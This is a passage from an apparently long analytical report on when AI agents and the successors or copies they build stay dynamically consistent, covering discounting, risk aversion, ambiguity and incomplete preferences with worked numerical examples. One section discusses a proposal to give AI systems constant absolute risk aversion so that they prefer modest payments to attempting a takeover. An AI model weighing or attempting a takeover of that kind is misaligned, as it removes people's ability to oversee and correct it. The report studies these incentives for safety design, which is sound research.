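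But "caring equally" is ambiguous when the number of copies is uncertain. In one of Armstrong's examples, a coin toss decides whether there will be one copy or two. Each copy, without knowing how the coin landed, can buy a coupon that pays £1 if there are two. Suppose the coupon costs £0.60. A builder that adds up its copies' winnings counts a gain of £0.80 if there are two copies and a loss of £0.60 if there is one, so buying is worth +£0.10 on average. A builder that averages their winnings counts a gain of £0.40 if there are two, so buying is worth −£0.10. The first will pay up to two-thirds of a pound and the second up to half a pound. A builder that adds and a successor that averages would disagree about whether to buy at any price in between, although neither favours one copy over another.

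### What counts as an agent's future

Orseau (2014) models agents that occupy *slots*, such as robot bodies or computers. At each step, the environment can copy an agent into other slots or delete it, so the agent needs a rule about whose future rewards count as its own. Orseau compares several:

- A **copy-centred** agent counts the rewards of all its copies.
- A **static slot-centred** agent counts only the rewards that arrive in one fixed slot, as if the slot were its bank account.
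- A **dynamic slot-centred** agent counts the rewards in whichever slot it thinks it currently occupies.

The copy-centred agent averages over its copies because giving each of them full weight could make the total infinite. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a population that doubles at every step, the total weight would grow by a factor of 1.8 per step.

After a split, each copy-centred copy ignores its sibling, just as North ignores South. This causes no conflict in Orseau's model because he rules out interaction between copies, so a copy that does the best it can for its own branch also raises the average that its builder cared about. The conflict between North and South therefore requires both that each copy favours itself and that its choices affect the other.

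A dynamic slot-centred agent can disagree with its copy even if the copies don't interact. Suppose such an agent is in slot 1 and knows that the environment will copy it into slots 1 and 2. Each copy will then choose between action A, which earns 6 in slot 1 and nothing in slot 2, and action B, which earns 4 in either slot. The original agent cares only about slot 1, so it wants the copy there to choose A. But that copy can't tell which slot it is in. It thinks A has an even chance of earning 6 or nothing, for an expected value of 3, so it chooses B, which is certain to earn 4.

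If the copy in slot 1 learned its location from the environment, it would choose A. The disagreement arises because the formula depends on "here", and information about that location has been lost. A static slot-centred agent would avoid the disagreement, since both copies would still care about slot 1 and choose A.

Orseau requires his agents to be "time-consistent", by which he means that an agent must take the action it predicted it would take. His dynamic slot-centred agent meets this requirement by planning around a copy that will have different aims. In that respect it is a sophisticated chooser, but it can still be dynamically inconsistent.

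Copies also matter when they exist only briefly. Orseau's *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014) compares two ways of moving an agent to another slot. In the first, the agent itself moves, and a copy-centred agent accepts whenever the reward for moving is higher than the reward for staying. In the second, the environment copies the agent to the new slot and deletes the original one step later, after giving it a reward of zero.

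With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stays and earns 1 per step has a future worth 10. Suppose it instead copies itself whenever it can, and each new copy earns *R*. The value of this policy is *V* = ½(*R* + 0.9*V*), because the doomed original gets half the weight and earns nothing. This gives *V* = *R*/1.1, so the agent prefers copying only if *R* is above 11. With a discount factor of 0.99, *R* would have to be above 101.

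Each time the agent copies itself, it halves the weight on everything that happens to the surviving line. This makes the agent reluctant to copy itself, but it doesn't make the agent dynamically inconsistent, because the survivor's later rewards keep the same weights relative to one another.

Orseau contrasts this agent with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that learns which of all computable environments it is in. Once it has enough experience, AIXI accepts copying if the reward is at least slightly higher than for staying. An agent that consults its own history sees that it has survived every time, so it never expects to be deleted. If the reward is 2 for copying and 1 for staying, a copy-centred builder that knows the rules would refuse, while a successor that learned only from the survivors' experience would accept. Here they disagree because their beliefs differ.

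### Two lines that care about each other

When each agent has only one successor, it can avoid inconsistency by caring only about that successor's total welfare, but this may not be enough when there are two lines of successors. *Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism* (Nesje, 2022) studies families in which each generation cares about the next generation in its own and other families but can save only for its own children.

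Suppose there are two lines, North and South. Relative to its own payoff, each agent puts a weight of 0.6 on the next payoff in its own line and 0.3 on the next payoff in the other line. North's Agent 0 cares about North's Agent 2 by two routes:

- through North's Agent 1, with a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- through South's Agent 1, which also cares about North's Agent 2, with a weight of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

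Agent 0's weights on the payoffs in its own line are therefore 1, 0.6 and 0.45. Agent 0 wants North's Agent 1 to give up 1 unit if Agent 2 gains more than 0.6/0.45 = 1.33 units, but Agent 1 requires Agent 2 to gain more than 1/0.6 = 1.67 units.

This resembles the double counting in direct altruism, but the extra route runs through the other line, and no agent looks beyond the next generation. Dividing concern more evenly between the lines makes the disagreement worse. If each agent gives each line a weight of 0.45, Agent 0 requires a gain of only 1.11, while Agent 1 requires 2.22. Agent 1 cares equally about both lines' successors, but it still gives its own payoff more weight.

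Cooperation solves the problem because, if both lines agree to make the same sacrifices, Agent 0 can count the effects on both. Its total weights on the next two generations are then 0.9 and 0.81, which fall by a constant factor. Nesje finds that without cooperation each line saves too little, because its savings also benefit the present members of the other line, a benefit it has no reason to consider.

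### Successors with different patience

Successors may care about the same results but differ in patience. Suppose North discounts by a factor of 0.9 per period and South by a factor of 0.5. Agent 1 leaves a project to a manager that acts for both successors, and each period's results benefit them equally. If Agent 1 counts their views equally, its weight on each period is the average of North's and South's.

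| Periods ahead | North's weight | South's weight | Average | Ratio to previous average | North's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.757 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.806 | 85% |

North and South each have a constant discount factor, but their average doesn't. South soon cares little about later periods, so the average comes to reflect mostly North's view and the ratio rises towards 0.9.

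Suppose the manager must choose between 10 units at date 1 and 14 at date 2. At date 0, the 10 units are worth 7 and the 14 are worth 7.42, so Agent 1 plans to wait. If the manager gives North and South equal weight again at date 1, the 14 units are worth 0.7 × 14 = 9.8, so the manager takes the 10.

The manager can keep to the plan by carrying the original weights forward. At date 1, it gives North's view a weight of 0.9 and South's a weight of 0.5, so its weight on the next period is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5)/1.4 = 0.757. The 14 units are worth 10.6, so it waits. In Halevy's terms, the manager gives up time invariance to preserve consistency.

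South has reason to object because, by date 10, the carried weights give North more than 99% of the influence, even though both successors still exist and have as much at stake as before. A manager that restores equal weights each period treats them equally at every date but departs from Agent 1's plan. We can't use dynamic consistency to decide which manager is fairer.

The economists Stephen Marglin and Martin Feldstein pointed out in the 1960s that a constant discount factor for a society is hard to derive. Stéphane Zuber showed in 2011 that a group's preferences can both respect unanimity and be stationary only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that if members differ in patience, any method of combining their utilities that respects unanimity and doesn't just follow one member is time-inconsistent. Carrying the weights forward avoids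 this conclusion only because the manager's method changes from one date to the next.

Billot and Qu look for a way around the difficulty by asking when unanimity deserves respect. In their example, Ana and Bob are deciding whether to have a child. Ana would enjoy the first period and dislike the second, while Bob would dislike the first and enjoy the second. Ana is very patient, with a discount factor of 0.99, and Bob is very impatient, with a factor of 0.1. If the household gives their utilities equal weight, the numbers are:

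- **Ana:** 1.96 − 0.99 × 2 = −0.02
- **Bob:** −1.9 + 0.1 × 18 = −0.1

Ana and Bob are both against having a child, but for opposite reasons. If Ana had Bob's discount factor, she would be in favour, because 1.96 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.76. Billot and Qu call such agreement spurious. They respect a unanimous preference only if it would hold under every combination of one person's tastes with another's discount factor.

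This weaker condition still leads to averaged tastes and averaged weights, as in the table, and therefore to inconsistency. To get a constant discount factor, Billot and Qu assume stationarity and apply their unanimity condition only to options that are identical after the first two periods. The group's discount factor must then be an average of its members' factors. If North and South have equal influence, it would be 0.7, giving weights of 1, 0.7, 0.49 and 0.343. A manager that applies these weights from each new date will follow the plan.

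The price is that the manager may overrule both successors when an option affects more than two periods. Suppose a proposal brings 4.6 units now, costs 14 in the next period and brings 10 in the period after that. The three judge it as follows:

- **North:** 4.6 − 0.9 × 14 + 0.81 × 10 = +0.1
- **South:** 4.6 − 0.5 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 = +0.1
- **The manager:** 4.6 − 0.7 × 14 + 0.49 × 10 = −0.3

North and South have the same tastes here, so their agreement isn't spurious in Billot and Qu's sense. The manager rejects the proposal anyway.

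Billot and Qu also consider a compromise that respects this kind of unanimity over three periods and requires stationarity only in later periods. The result is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. For North and South, β is 0.49/0.53, or about 0.92, and δ is about 0.76. The manager would then accept the proposal above, because its first three weights would be the true averages, 1, 0.7 and 0.53. But the manager would no longer be dynamically consistent.

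### One treat and two children

In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that someone indifferent between two outcomes must also be indifferent between either outcome and a coin toss between them.

The coin lands in the daughter's favour. The son points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat outright, and that she now has the same two options again. Must she toss again?

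Copies can create the same problem. Suppose Agent 1 has one block of computing time to give to one of two copies, North or South. It values the use of the block at 10 units, minus 4 times the difference between the copies' chances of getting it. Giving the block to North outright is worth 10 − 4 = 6, and a fair coin toss is worth 10.

If the coin favours North and Agent 1 considers only what can still happen, giving North the block is worth 6 and tossing again is worth 10. The same will be true after every later toss. If each toss uses up 1 unit of computing time, Agent 1 will keep tossing until the block is worthless. An agent that foresaw this would do better to give the block away without tossing.

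In reply, Machina applies his rule that an agent should judge its options as parts of the original gamble. The mother can tell her son that he has had his chance, and Agent 1 should count what it would have done if the coin had favoured South:

| After the coin favours North | North's overall chance | South's overall chance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give North the block | ½ | ½ | 10 |
| Toss again | ¼ | ¾ | 8 |
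| Give South the block | 0 | 1 | 6 |

On this view, a second toss would be unfair to North, because South would get two chances to win and North would have to win twice. Agent 1 gives North the block, as it planned.

The other reply includes fairness in the description of the outcome. "North gets the block after a fair toss" and "North gets the block because Agent 1 picked it" are then different outcomes, worth 10 and 6. The toss is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, as expected utility theory requires, and the preference for tossing no longer violates independence. After the toss, giving North the block is still worth 10, and another toss would only add to the cost. The philosopher John Broome has defended this way of describing outcomes.

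Critics worry that the second reply makes independence empty, because we could remove any apparent violation by describing the outcomes finely enough. Broome answers that we may distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. That seems plausible for fairness, but it means we must decide which preferences are rational before we can apply the axiom. The second reply also creates some impossible gambles. Expected utility theory usually lets an agent compare receiving any outcome for certain with any lottery, but nobody can receive "the block after a fair toss" for certain without a toss.

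The two replies differ over one of Armstrong's principles, that agents should decide alike in problems with the same choices, probabilities and consequences, however those problems came about. He supports it by imagining an agent that has forgotten what happened before. Intuitively, the agent shouldn't pay to recover its memories just to make its present decision. But a mother who had forgotten whether she had already tossed the coin might well pay to find out. On Machina's view, the principle is wrong for agents like her. If fairness is part of the outcome, the principle can stand, because giving away the treat has different consequences depending on whether she tossed the coin first.

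The second reply also fits the consistency proof for agents with shared goals, which allows utility to depend on complete histories. If Agent 1 tosses the coin and a successor hands over the block, the two agents will agree as long as both value a fair procedure and the successor knows the result of the toss.

Both replies therefore depend on a reliable record. If the record is always lost, the successor tosses again whichever way the first coin landed. Each copy still has an even chance, so the only harm is an extra toss. But if South can erase the record whenever it loses the first toss, the successor tosses again only in those cases, and North's chance falls to ¼.

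## Attitudes to risk and the choice of a successor

A risk-averse agent will give up some average gain to make a bad result less likely. In an online exchange about AI safety, one participant argued that such an agent might still build a successor that takes risks, because choosing a successor is like choosing a policy, and an agent can dislike each risk on its own but like the policy of taking all of them. The example was a casino button that wins $1 with probability 0.6 and loses $1 with probability 0.4. A cautious agent might refuse to press it once but be willing to press another button that places the same bet 100 times, and building a risk-taking successor would be like pressing the second button.

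Each bet gains 20 cents on average, so 100 bets gain an average of $20. The standard deviation of the total is about $9.80, rather than the $5 given in the exchange, and the chance of losing money overall is under 2%. Taking all 100 bets therefore looks much safer than taking one, but whether a risk-averse agent should accept one option and refuse the other depends on how it evaluates risk.

### One bet or a hundred

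In expected utility theory, an agent is averse to risking money if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The simplest case is *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA, where wealth *w* has a utility of 1 − e^(−α*w*). The coefficient α measures how risk-averse the agent is. The aversion is constant in that the agent's wealth doesn't affect how it treats a given bet.

Suppose the agent starts with nothing, which has a utility of 0. One press of the button has an expected utility of 1 − *m*, where *m* = 0.6e^(−α) + 0.4e^α, so the agent refuses to press it if *m* is above 1. This happens when α is above ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

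The expected utility of 100 independent bets is 1 − *m*¹⁰⁰. Since *m*¹⁰⁰ is above 1 exactly when *m* is, the agent refuses 100 bets at the same values of α at which it refuses one.

| α | *m* | Expected utility of one bet | Expected utility of 100 bets | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.984 | +0.016 | +0.79 | Accepts either |
| 0.5 | 1.023 | −0.023 | −9.1 | Refuses both |

With α = 0.5, the agent turns down an average gain of $20 because it cares so much about the unlikely losses. Losing $10 would lower its utility by 147, while no gain, however large, could raise it by more than 1.

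The economist Paul Samuelson proved a more general result in 1963. If an expected utility maximiser would refuse a bet at every level of wealth it might reach during a series of such bets, it must also refuse the series. In a series of 100, it would rather stop after 99 bets than take the last one, whatever it has won or lost by then. For the same reason, it would rather stop after 98 than after 99, and so on back to the first bet.

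The result is different if the agent becomes less risk-averse as it gets richer. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson considers a donor who can either cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. If the utility of curing *v* people is ln(*v* + 1) and the choice comes up once, the donor prefers the certain cure, which has an expected utility of 0.69, compared with 0.05 for the gamble. If the choice comes up 10,000 times, the donor prefers gambling every time, which has an expected utility of 9.22, compared with 9.21 for always choosing the certain cure.

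This can make the builder and successor disagree if the successor judges each choice as though it were the only one. But if both agents count everyone the chain cures, they agree. Even the agent making the last choice will usually gamble, because by then the chain has cured about 10,000 people and curing one more adds little utility.

Wilkinson states a theorem that would make this pattern very common. It says that, given enough repetitions, any agent whose absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth should prefer the option with the higher average, which is too strong as stated. An agent with the utility function 2 − e^(−0.5*w*) − e^(−*w*) becomes less risk-averse as it gets richer, but its absolute risk aversion never falls below 0.5. It refuses the casino bet at every level of wealth, so by Samuelson's result it refuses any number of them. Logarithmic utility behaves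 differently because its absolute risk aversion falls towards zero.

An expected utility maximiser that considers the whole series of bets therefore has no reason to build a successor with a different attitude to risk. The exchange's claim holds only if someone judges the bets one by one or the agent follows a theory other than expected utility.

### Rank-dependent utility

One alternative to expected utility theory is *rank-dependent utility*, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982. The philosopher Lara Buchak has since defended a version of it as a theory of rational choice. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and starts with the utility of the worst. For each better outcome, it adds the gain in utility over the outcome ranked just below, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well and *r* is a function that expresses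 the agent's attitude to risk.

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is expected utility. Buchak often uses *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives less weight to improvements the agent is unlikely to get. A gamble is then worth what the agent would get on average if it played twice independently and kept the worse result. The single casino bet is worth −1 + 2 × 0.6² = −0.28, so the agent refuses it even if every dollar adds the same utility.

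Such an agent can disagree with its successor. Suppose that 0, 1 and 5 million dollars have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5. The chain receives 1 million dollars with probability 0.89, and with probability 0.11 Agent 2 chooses between 1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

For Agent 1, the safe plan guarantees 1 million. The risky plan gives an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The French economist Maurice Allais made this comparison famous. Many people choose the certain million here but prefer the riskier option when both options are unlikely to pay.

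| When the agent evaluates the options | 1 million for certain | Gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.99² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.985 | 1 million |
| When Agent 2 gets to choose | 1 | 1.5 × (10/11)² = 1.24 | Gamble |

Agent 1 wants Agent 2 to take the million, but Agent 2 gambles, although both have the same utilities and the same function *r*. At the start, gambling would add a 1% chance of nothing to an otherwise certain million, and the 10% chance of the larger prize is too small to make up for it. By the time Agent 2 chooses, the gamble is likely to win the larger prize. An expected utility maximiser with these utilities would prefer the gamble at both points, since its expected utility is 1.04 against 1 at the start and 1.36 against 1 when Agent 2 chooses.

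Agent 1 would therefore give up to 0.015 units of utility for a successor that was guaranteed to take the million. If utility rises evenly between $0 and $1 million, that is about $15,000.

Agent 1 can't solve the problem by building an expected utility maximiser with its own utilities, because that successor would gamble too. The maximiser would have to give 5 million a utility below 1.1. Agent 1 could instead build a successor that followed Machina's rule and kept counting the 89% chance that has already failed to come up. That successor would score the gamble at 0.985 and turn it down. Hammond's theorem implies that, without a rule like this, departures from expected utility will cause a conflict in at least some trees.

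### A game between successive agents

The successor takes more risk than its builder wants in the Allais case, but less in a long series of bets. The second case is closer to the one discussed in the online exchange.

Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets, which together would gain him $5,000 on average, with only about a 0.04% chance of an overall loss. Samuelson showed that the colleague can't be maximising expected utility if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the 100 bets.

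Rank-dependent utility does fit his answers, as *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) shows. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and each dollar valued equally, one bet is worth −$25, two are worth −$12.50, three are worth about $9, and 100 are worth about $4,155. Thoma gives $4,004.56 for the 100 bets, but the choice is the same.

Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, argues that such an agent will refuse all 100 bets, even though expecting 99 more might seem a reason to accept each one as it comes. He divides the agent into 100 *time-slices*, one for each bet, and assumes that a slice can choose only for itself. An early slice can hope or intend that later slices will accept their bets, but it can't accept those bets for them. Similarly, you can't eat a conference dinner today if it is two weeks away, but you can tell the organiser today that you want the vegan dish, which makes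 it awkward to eat anything else.

The last slice faces a single bet, so it refuses, whatever has happened before. The slice before it foresees this, so its own bet also stands alone and it refuses too. The same reasoning applies back to the first slice, so the agent gets nothing, although it would have preferred to take all 100 bets.

Stefánsson compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, though all would do better if everyone cooperated. The comparison fits only the later slices. The first slice would accept its bet if it knew the rest would accept theirs. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², only the last slice would refuse whatever the others did. The second-to-last would accept if it knew the last would, because two bets are worth −$12.50 and the last bet alone is worth −$25. The third-to-last would then accept too, and so on. Agent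 1 could therefore secure the whole series by binding only the agent that makes the final choice.

The agent would pay up to $4,155 for this, or for a risk-neutral successor that took every bet of its own accord. The claim in the online exchange is correct for such an agent, which refuses the bet when it is offered once but has good reason to build a successor that accepts.

The same agent needs the opposite in the Allais case, where a successor that maximised expected utility would break the plan. A builder with rank-dependent preferences therefore can't simply make its successors bolder or more cautious in every decision, and has to know which decisions they will face.

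The unravelling also depends on each agent learning how the earlier bets turned out. Suppose nobody sees any results until the end. The last agent then has 99 unresolved bets, worth about $4,109, and a 100th would raise their value to $4,155, so it accepts. The earlier agents can foresee this and accept too. An expected utility maximiser never loses by giving its successor free information that only the successor can use, but an agent in this example might pay to keep the results secret.

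### Planning for the whole series

A resolute agent would escape the problem by deciding to accept every bet and then doing so. Stefánsson thinks this can't be rational, because the last slice would have to choose against its own preference. He also argues that anyone who recommends resoluteness here should recommend it to separate people in a prisoner's dilemma, since in both cases no one can choose for anyone else.

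Defenders of resolute choice for a single person can reply that a person has a special reason to carry out their own earlier intentions. Stefánsson thinks this is irrelevant, because one time-slice of a person still can't make another cooperate. Even if the reply works for people, it is harder to apply to a chain of AI agents, where Agent 100 may be a different program with no earlier intentions of its own to carry out.

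Thoma presents the choice as a dilemma for rank-dependent utility. If agents consider all the risks they expect to face and stick to their plans, they behave almost as if they weren't risk-averse about small bets, and the theory no longer explains the caution it was meant to justify. If they may instead consider each bet separately, their choices depend on how they group their decisions, so knowing an agent's function *r* isn't enough to predict what it will do.

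Stefánsson accepts that an agent should take its future bets into account, but denies that this makes its behaviour unpredictable. An agent that can neither choose resolutely nor bind its later time-slices refuses every bet, whether or not it looks ahead. A builder that knew its successors used backward induction could therefore easily predict that they would refuse every bet, though it wouldn't like that outcome.

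Wilkinson thinks Thoma's conclusion is too strong even for resolute agents. Rank-dependent utility and expected value can still differ on options with the same average, on choices with particularly high stakes, and on choices near the end of a life. An agent offered either one certain cure or an even chance of two or none can keep preferring the certain cure however often it faces the choice. A chain of agents may also face one decision that matters far more than all the others, and ordinary bets do little to offset the risk of getting it wrong.

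### Constant risk aversion as a design

A designer can avoid these conflicts by choosing a form of risk aversion consistent with expected utility theory. Forethought recommends training AI systems to have approximately constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over their own wealth, so that they would accept modest payments instead of attempting a takeover. With a risk-aversion coefficient of α = 0.01 per dollar, an AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

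Forethought argues that these preferences seem reflectively stable, so a sophisticated AI would have no reason to abandon them on reflection. An agent with CARA preferences satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so if its probabilities are also coherent, no series of trades it would accept can leave it worse off for certain. Expecting to face many independent choices, or having many copies that do, also gives it no reason to take more risks, because if it dislikes each bet, it dislikes the whole set.

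CARA has a further advantage when one agent takes over from another. Suppose an agent's utility is instead the square root of the chain's total earnings, and Agent 1 has earned $100. Agent 2 can take $10 for certain or an even chance of $24 or nothing. If Agent 2 counts the chain's total, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 10.57 to 10.49. If it counts only its own earnings, the certain $10 is better, by 3.16 to 2.45. In that case the two agents disagree, because Agent 2 leaves out the $100 that Agent 1 earned.

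Under CARA, resetting the count doesn't change which option an agent prefers. The earlier $100 multiplies e^(−α*w*) by the same factor in every outcome, so the ranking of the options stays the same. An independent gamble that is still unresolved also multiplies every option's average by a single factor. Agent 2 therefore doesn't need to know what its predecessor won or which of its bets are still running. Each agent can count wealth from its own starting point and still follow the original plan, just as it can count time from its own start under a constant discount factor.

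An exact copy can still disagree with its builder if it measures wealth at a different date. Forethought defines wealth to include the present value of future payments, and in its main example the AI discounts them by 10% a year. Suppose Agent 2 will be able to bet at the casino's odds a year from now. With α = 0.01, it will accept stakes up to $40.55. But to Agent 1, each dollar won or lost a year from now is worth only 1/1.1 dollars today, so it wants Agent 2 to accept stakes up to $44.60, and the two disagree about any stake in between.

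Agent 1 would therefore prefer a successor with a coefficient of about 0.0091 to an exact copy of itself, so it isn't reflectively stable in this report's sense. The conflict arises only if each version applies the whole definition of its preferences from its own date. It goes away if every agent values money as of the same date, or if each builder lowers the coefficient to allow for discounting.

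Forethought's argument about copies also applies only to independent bets. Copies of one model may well make the same mistakes, so their bets can succeed or fail together. Suppose that α is 0.1 and Agent 1 cares about its copies' total wealth. Agent 1 accepts stakes up to $4.05 at the casino's odds, so it would let one copy bet $1. If five copies each bet $1 on the same spin, they are together placing a $5 bet, which Agent 1 would refuse. Copies that consider only their own wealth will still each bet $1. Agent 1 therefore wants its copies to be more cautious than they would be if each applied Agent 1's formula to its own wealth.

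Another difficulty is that an AI may want money only for what it can buy. Suppose a chain has $600 and wants money only to buy a machine that costs $1,000. An agent offered either $300 for certain or an even chance of $400 should take the chance, because $900 won't buy the machine. If the machine later becomes cheaper, or the agent finds something else to buy, its attitude to the same gamble can change while its goal stays the same. Agents that share the goal will still agree, but they won't keep a constant aversion to risking dollars. Forethought acknowledges that an AI's preferences will probably depend on what its wealth can achieve, and proposes CARA as an ideal to approximate.

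Caution about small bets can also commit an expected utility maximiser to strange preferences about large ones. Thoma reports an example from the economists Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler, in which such an agent turns down an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 at every level of wealth. It must then turn down every even-odds bet that could lose $100, no matter how much it could win. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* argues on such grounds that expected utility theory can't plausibly explain people's caution over $10, $100 or $1,000.

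Forethought's example agent shows how severe the effect can be. With α = 0.01, it refuses any even-odds bet that could lose more than $69. It also refuses the set of 100 bets that Samuelson's colleague wanted, even though together they would gain $5,000 on average. It refuses mainly because it might lose around 95 of them, and the chance of that is less than one in 10²¹.

This doesn't show that the preferences are unstable. Forethought grants that they seem unwise to people, but an agent that has them would judge a bolder successor by its own utility function, and the successor would do worse by that standard. A smaller coefficient makes the preferences less odd but requires larger payments. With α = 0.000001, the agent is almost neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but Forethought would have to offer it about $3.94 million instead of the $394.

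Stefánsson (2018) defends moderate caution about a single favourable bet, arguing that the best axiomatic case against it relies on an assumption that defenders of such caution should doubt. This argument supports an agent that wants to refuse one bet but accept 100, though that agent may then have to bind its successors. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) refuses both, so it does not need to bind them.

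Real AI systems can only approximate CARA preferences. Forethought argues that this gives them no reason to abandon CARA, because changing their preferences wouldn't remove their computational limits. But some preferences are harder to approximate than others. With α = 0.01, ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds the utility of $4,000 to exactly 1, so an agent that compared utilities this way would be indifferent between $4,000 and any larger sum. It could avoid the error by comparing values of e^(−α*w*) directly, but an agent building a successor would need to check that the successor did so too.

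### Ambiguity

The agents discussed so far have all known the odds. An agent faces *ambiguity* when it can't settle on a single probability, and it is *ambiguity-averse* if it prefers options whose odds it knows. One common model gives the agent a range of probabilities and has it judge each option by the probability in that range that is worst for that option.

*The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) gives an example in which such an agent disagrees with its later self. The agent puts the probability of a hypothesis between 0.3 and 0.7. It is waiting for a signal that has an 80% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. After seeing the signal, the agent can take a safe payoff of 0.3 or a bet that pays 1 if the hypothesis is true and −1 if it is false.

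If the signal appears, applying Bayes' rule to the whole range gives probabilities from about 0.63 to 0.90. The bet is worth 0.26 in the worst case, so the earlier agent plans to take the safe payoff. Suppose its successor instead uses the latest data to draw up a new range, 0.7 to 0.9. The bet is now worth at least 0.4, so the successor takes it. Both agents have seen the same evidence and want the same thing, but they choose differently because the successor replaced the range instead of updating it.

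Yanç proves that this is hard to avoid in a system that learns. If there is ambiguity to begin with and the evidence is rich enough, no rule for drawing up new ranges can both always match the updated old range and narrow down to the truth.

Inheriting the range prevents that reversal, but it doesn't make the chain consistent in general. Suppose the successor can bet on the hypothesis if the signal appears and against it if the signal doesn't. At the start, the plan to bet in both cases carries no ambiguity. It is worth 0.6 whatever the probability of the hypothesis, because a probability that makes one bet worse makes the other better. Taking the safe payoff in both cases is worth only 0.3. Once the successor knows whether the signal has appeared, only one of the bets remains. Its worst case is 0.26, so the successor takes the safe payoff and abandons the plan.

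## Agents with incomplete preferences that can create subagents

The agents so far could compare any two outcomes. An agent has *incomplete preferences* if it leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Suppose a chain of agents wants both mathematics and physics problems solved but has no fixed rule for how many of one are worth how many of the other. Let A be 10 solved mathematics problems, A-minus be 9, and B be 10 solved physics problems. The agents prefer A to A-minus, but they don't rank B against either.

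Leaving A and B unranked is different from finding them equally good. If A and B were equally good, B would be better than A-minus, because A-minus is worse than A. But the agent also leaves A-minus, which is A with one fewer mathematics problem, unranked against B. No utility function can represent these preferences, since B would need the same utility as both A and A-minus.

### A loss in two permitted swaps

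Agent 1 has A and may swap it for B, because it has no preference between them. Agent 2 then has B and may swap it for A-minus, because it has no preference between those either. The chain ends up with 9 solved problems when it could have kept 10, although both agents have the same preferences and neither acted against them.

The consistency proof for agents with shared goals doesn't rule this out, because it requires a utility function. The test also needs to change. It requires an agent to rank the plan at least as high as every other continuation, but an agent with incomplete preferences may have no ranking between the two. The natural replacement is to require only that the agent not rank any other continuation above the plan. Agent 1's plan to take B and keep it passes this test, because Agent 2 doesn't prefer A-minus to B. But Agent 2 doesn't prefer B to A-minus either, so it may still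 abandon the plan.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule that prevents the loss, called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each choice point, the agent takes two steps:

1. It looks at every plan it can still carry out and drops any that it ranks below another, along with any that is exactly as good as a dropped one. The remaining plans are acceptable.
2. From the acceptable plans, it picks any that it didn't rank below another acceptable plan at an earlier choice point.

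At the start, the chain can end up with A, B or A-minus. Agent 1 rules out A-minus because A is better, and may then choose either A or B. If it chooses B, A is no longer available, so Agent 2 finds both B and A-minus acceptable in the first step. The second step rules out A-minus because the chain could originally have had A, which is better, so Agent 2 keeps B.

The rule only chooses between options that the agent doesn't rank, so it never makes the agent act against its preferences, whereas a resolute chooser may have to. But like Machina's rule, it makes the choice depend on the past. If Agent 2 knew only its current options, it would have no objection to A-minus. So Agent 1 has to leave a record of what the chain has given up.

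Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. For naive choosers facing uncertainty, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it, which excludes some cases with predictors. The proof for sophisticated choosers doesn't need that assumption. Some of the proofs also require preferences to stay the same throughout the decision tree, so the rule doesn't settle disagreements between agents whose preferences refer to "me" or "now".

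Another worry is that after enough choices the agent will behave as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls *trammelling*. He argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows the decision tree. The agent picks one of several acceptable plans, and although we can then predict its later choices, it could just as well have picked another plan. Similarly, a mule that can't compare hay with water could head for either, even if we can predict where it will stop once it sets off.

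Options that the agent didn't foresee can narrow its choices. If it gave up A for B without expecting an offer of A-minus, it must still turn that offer down, though it doesn't rank B above A-minus. Petersen shows that this narrowing has a limit when options fall into groups, such as mathematics and physics, and the agent ranks everything within a group but nothing across groups. At least one option from each group then always remains open, so the agent can still choose freely between groups. This result doesn't cover decision trees with chance points, and the argument about known trees is conceptual, not a formal proof.

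### An agent as a committee

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) argues that an agent with incomplete preferences behaves like a committee whose members must all agree to any change. Wentworth calls the members subagents, although they are parts of one agent, not agents it has built. In the example above, one member would care about mathematics and the other about physics. The first would veto the swap from A to B, so the chain would keep A.

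Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such a committee does worse than it could, and that its members have a reason to sign a contract that completes its preferences. They imagine themselves, John and David, choosing a pizza topping together:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
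| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

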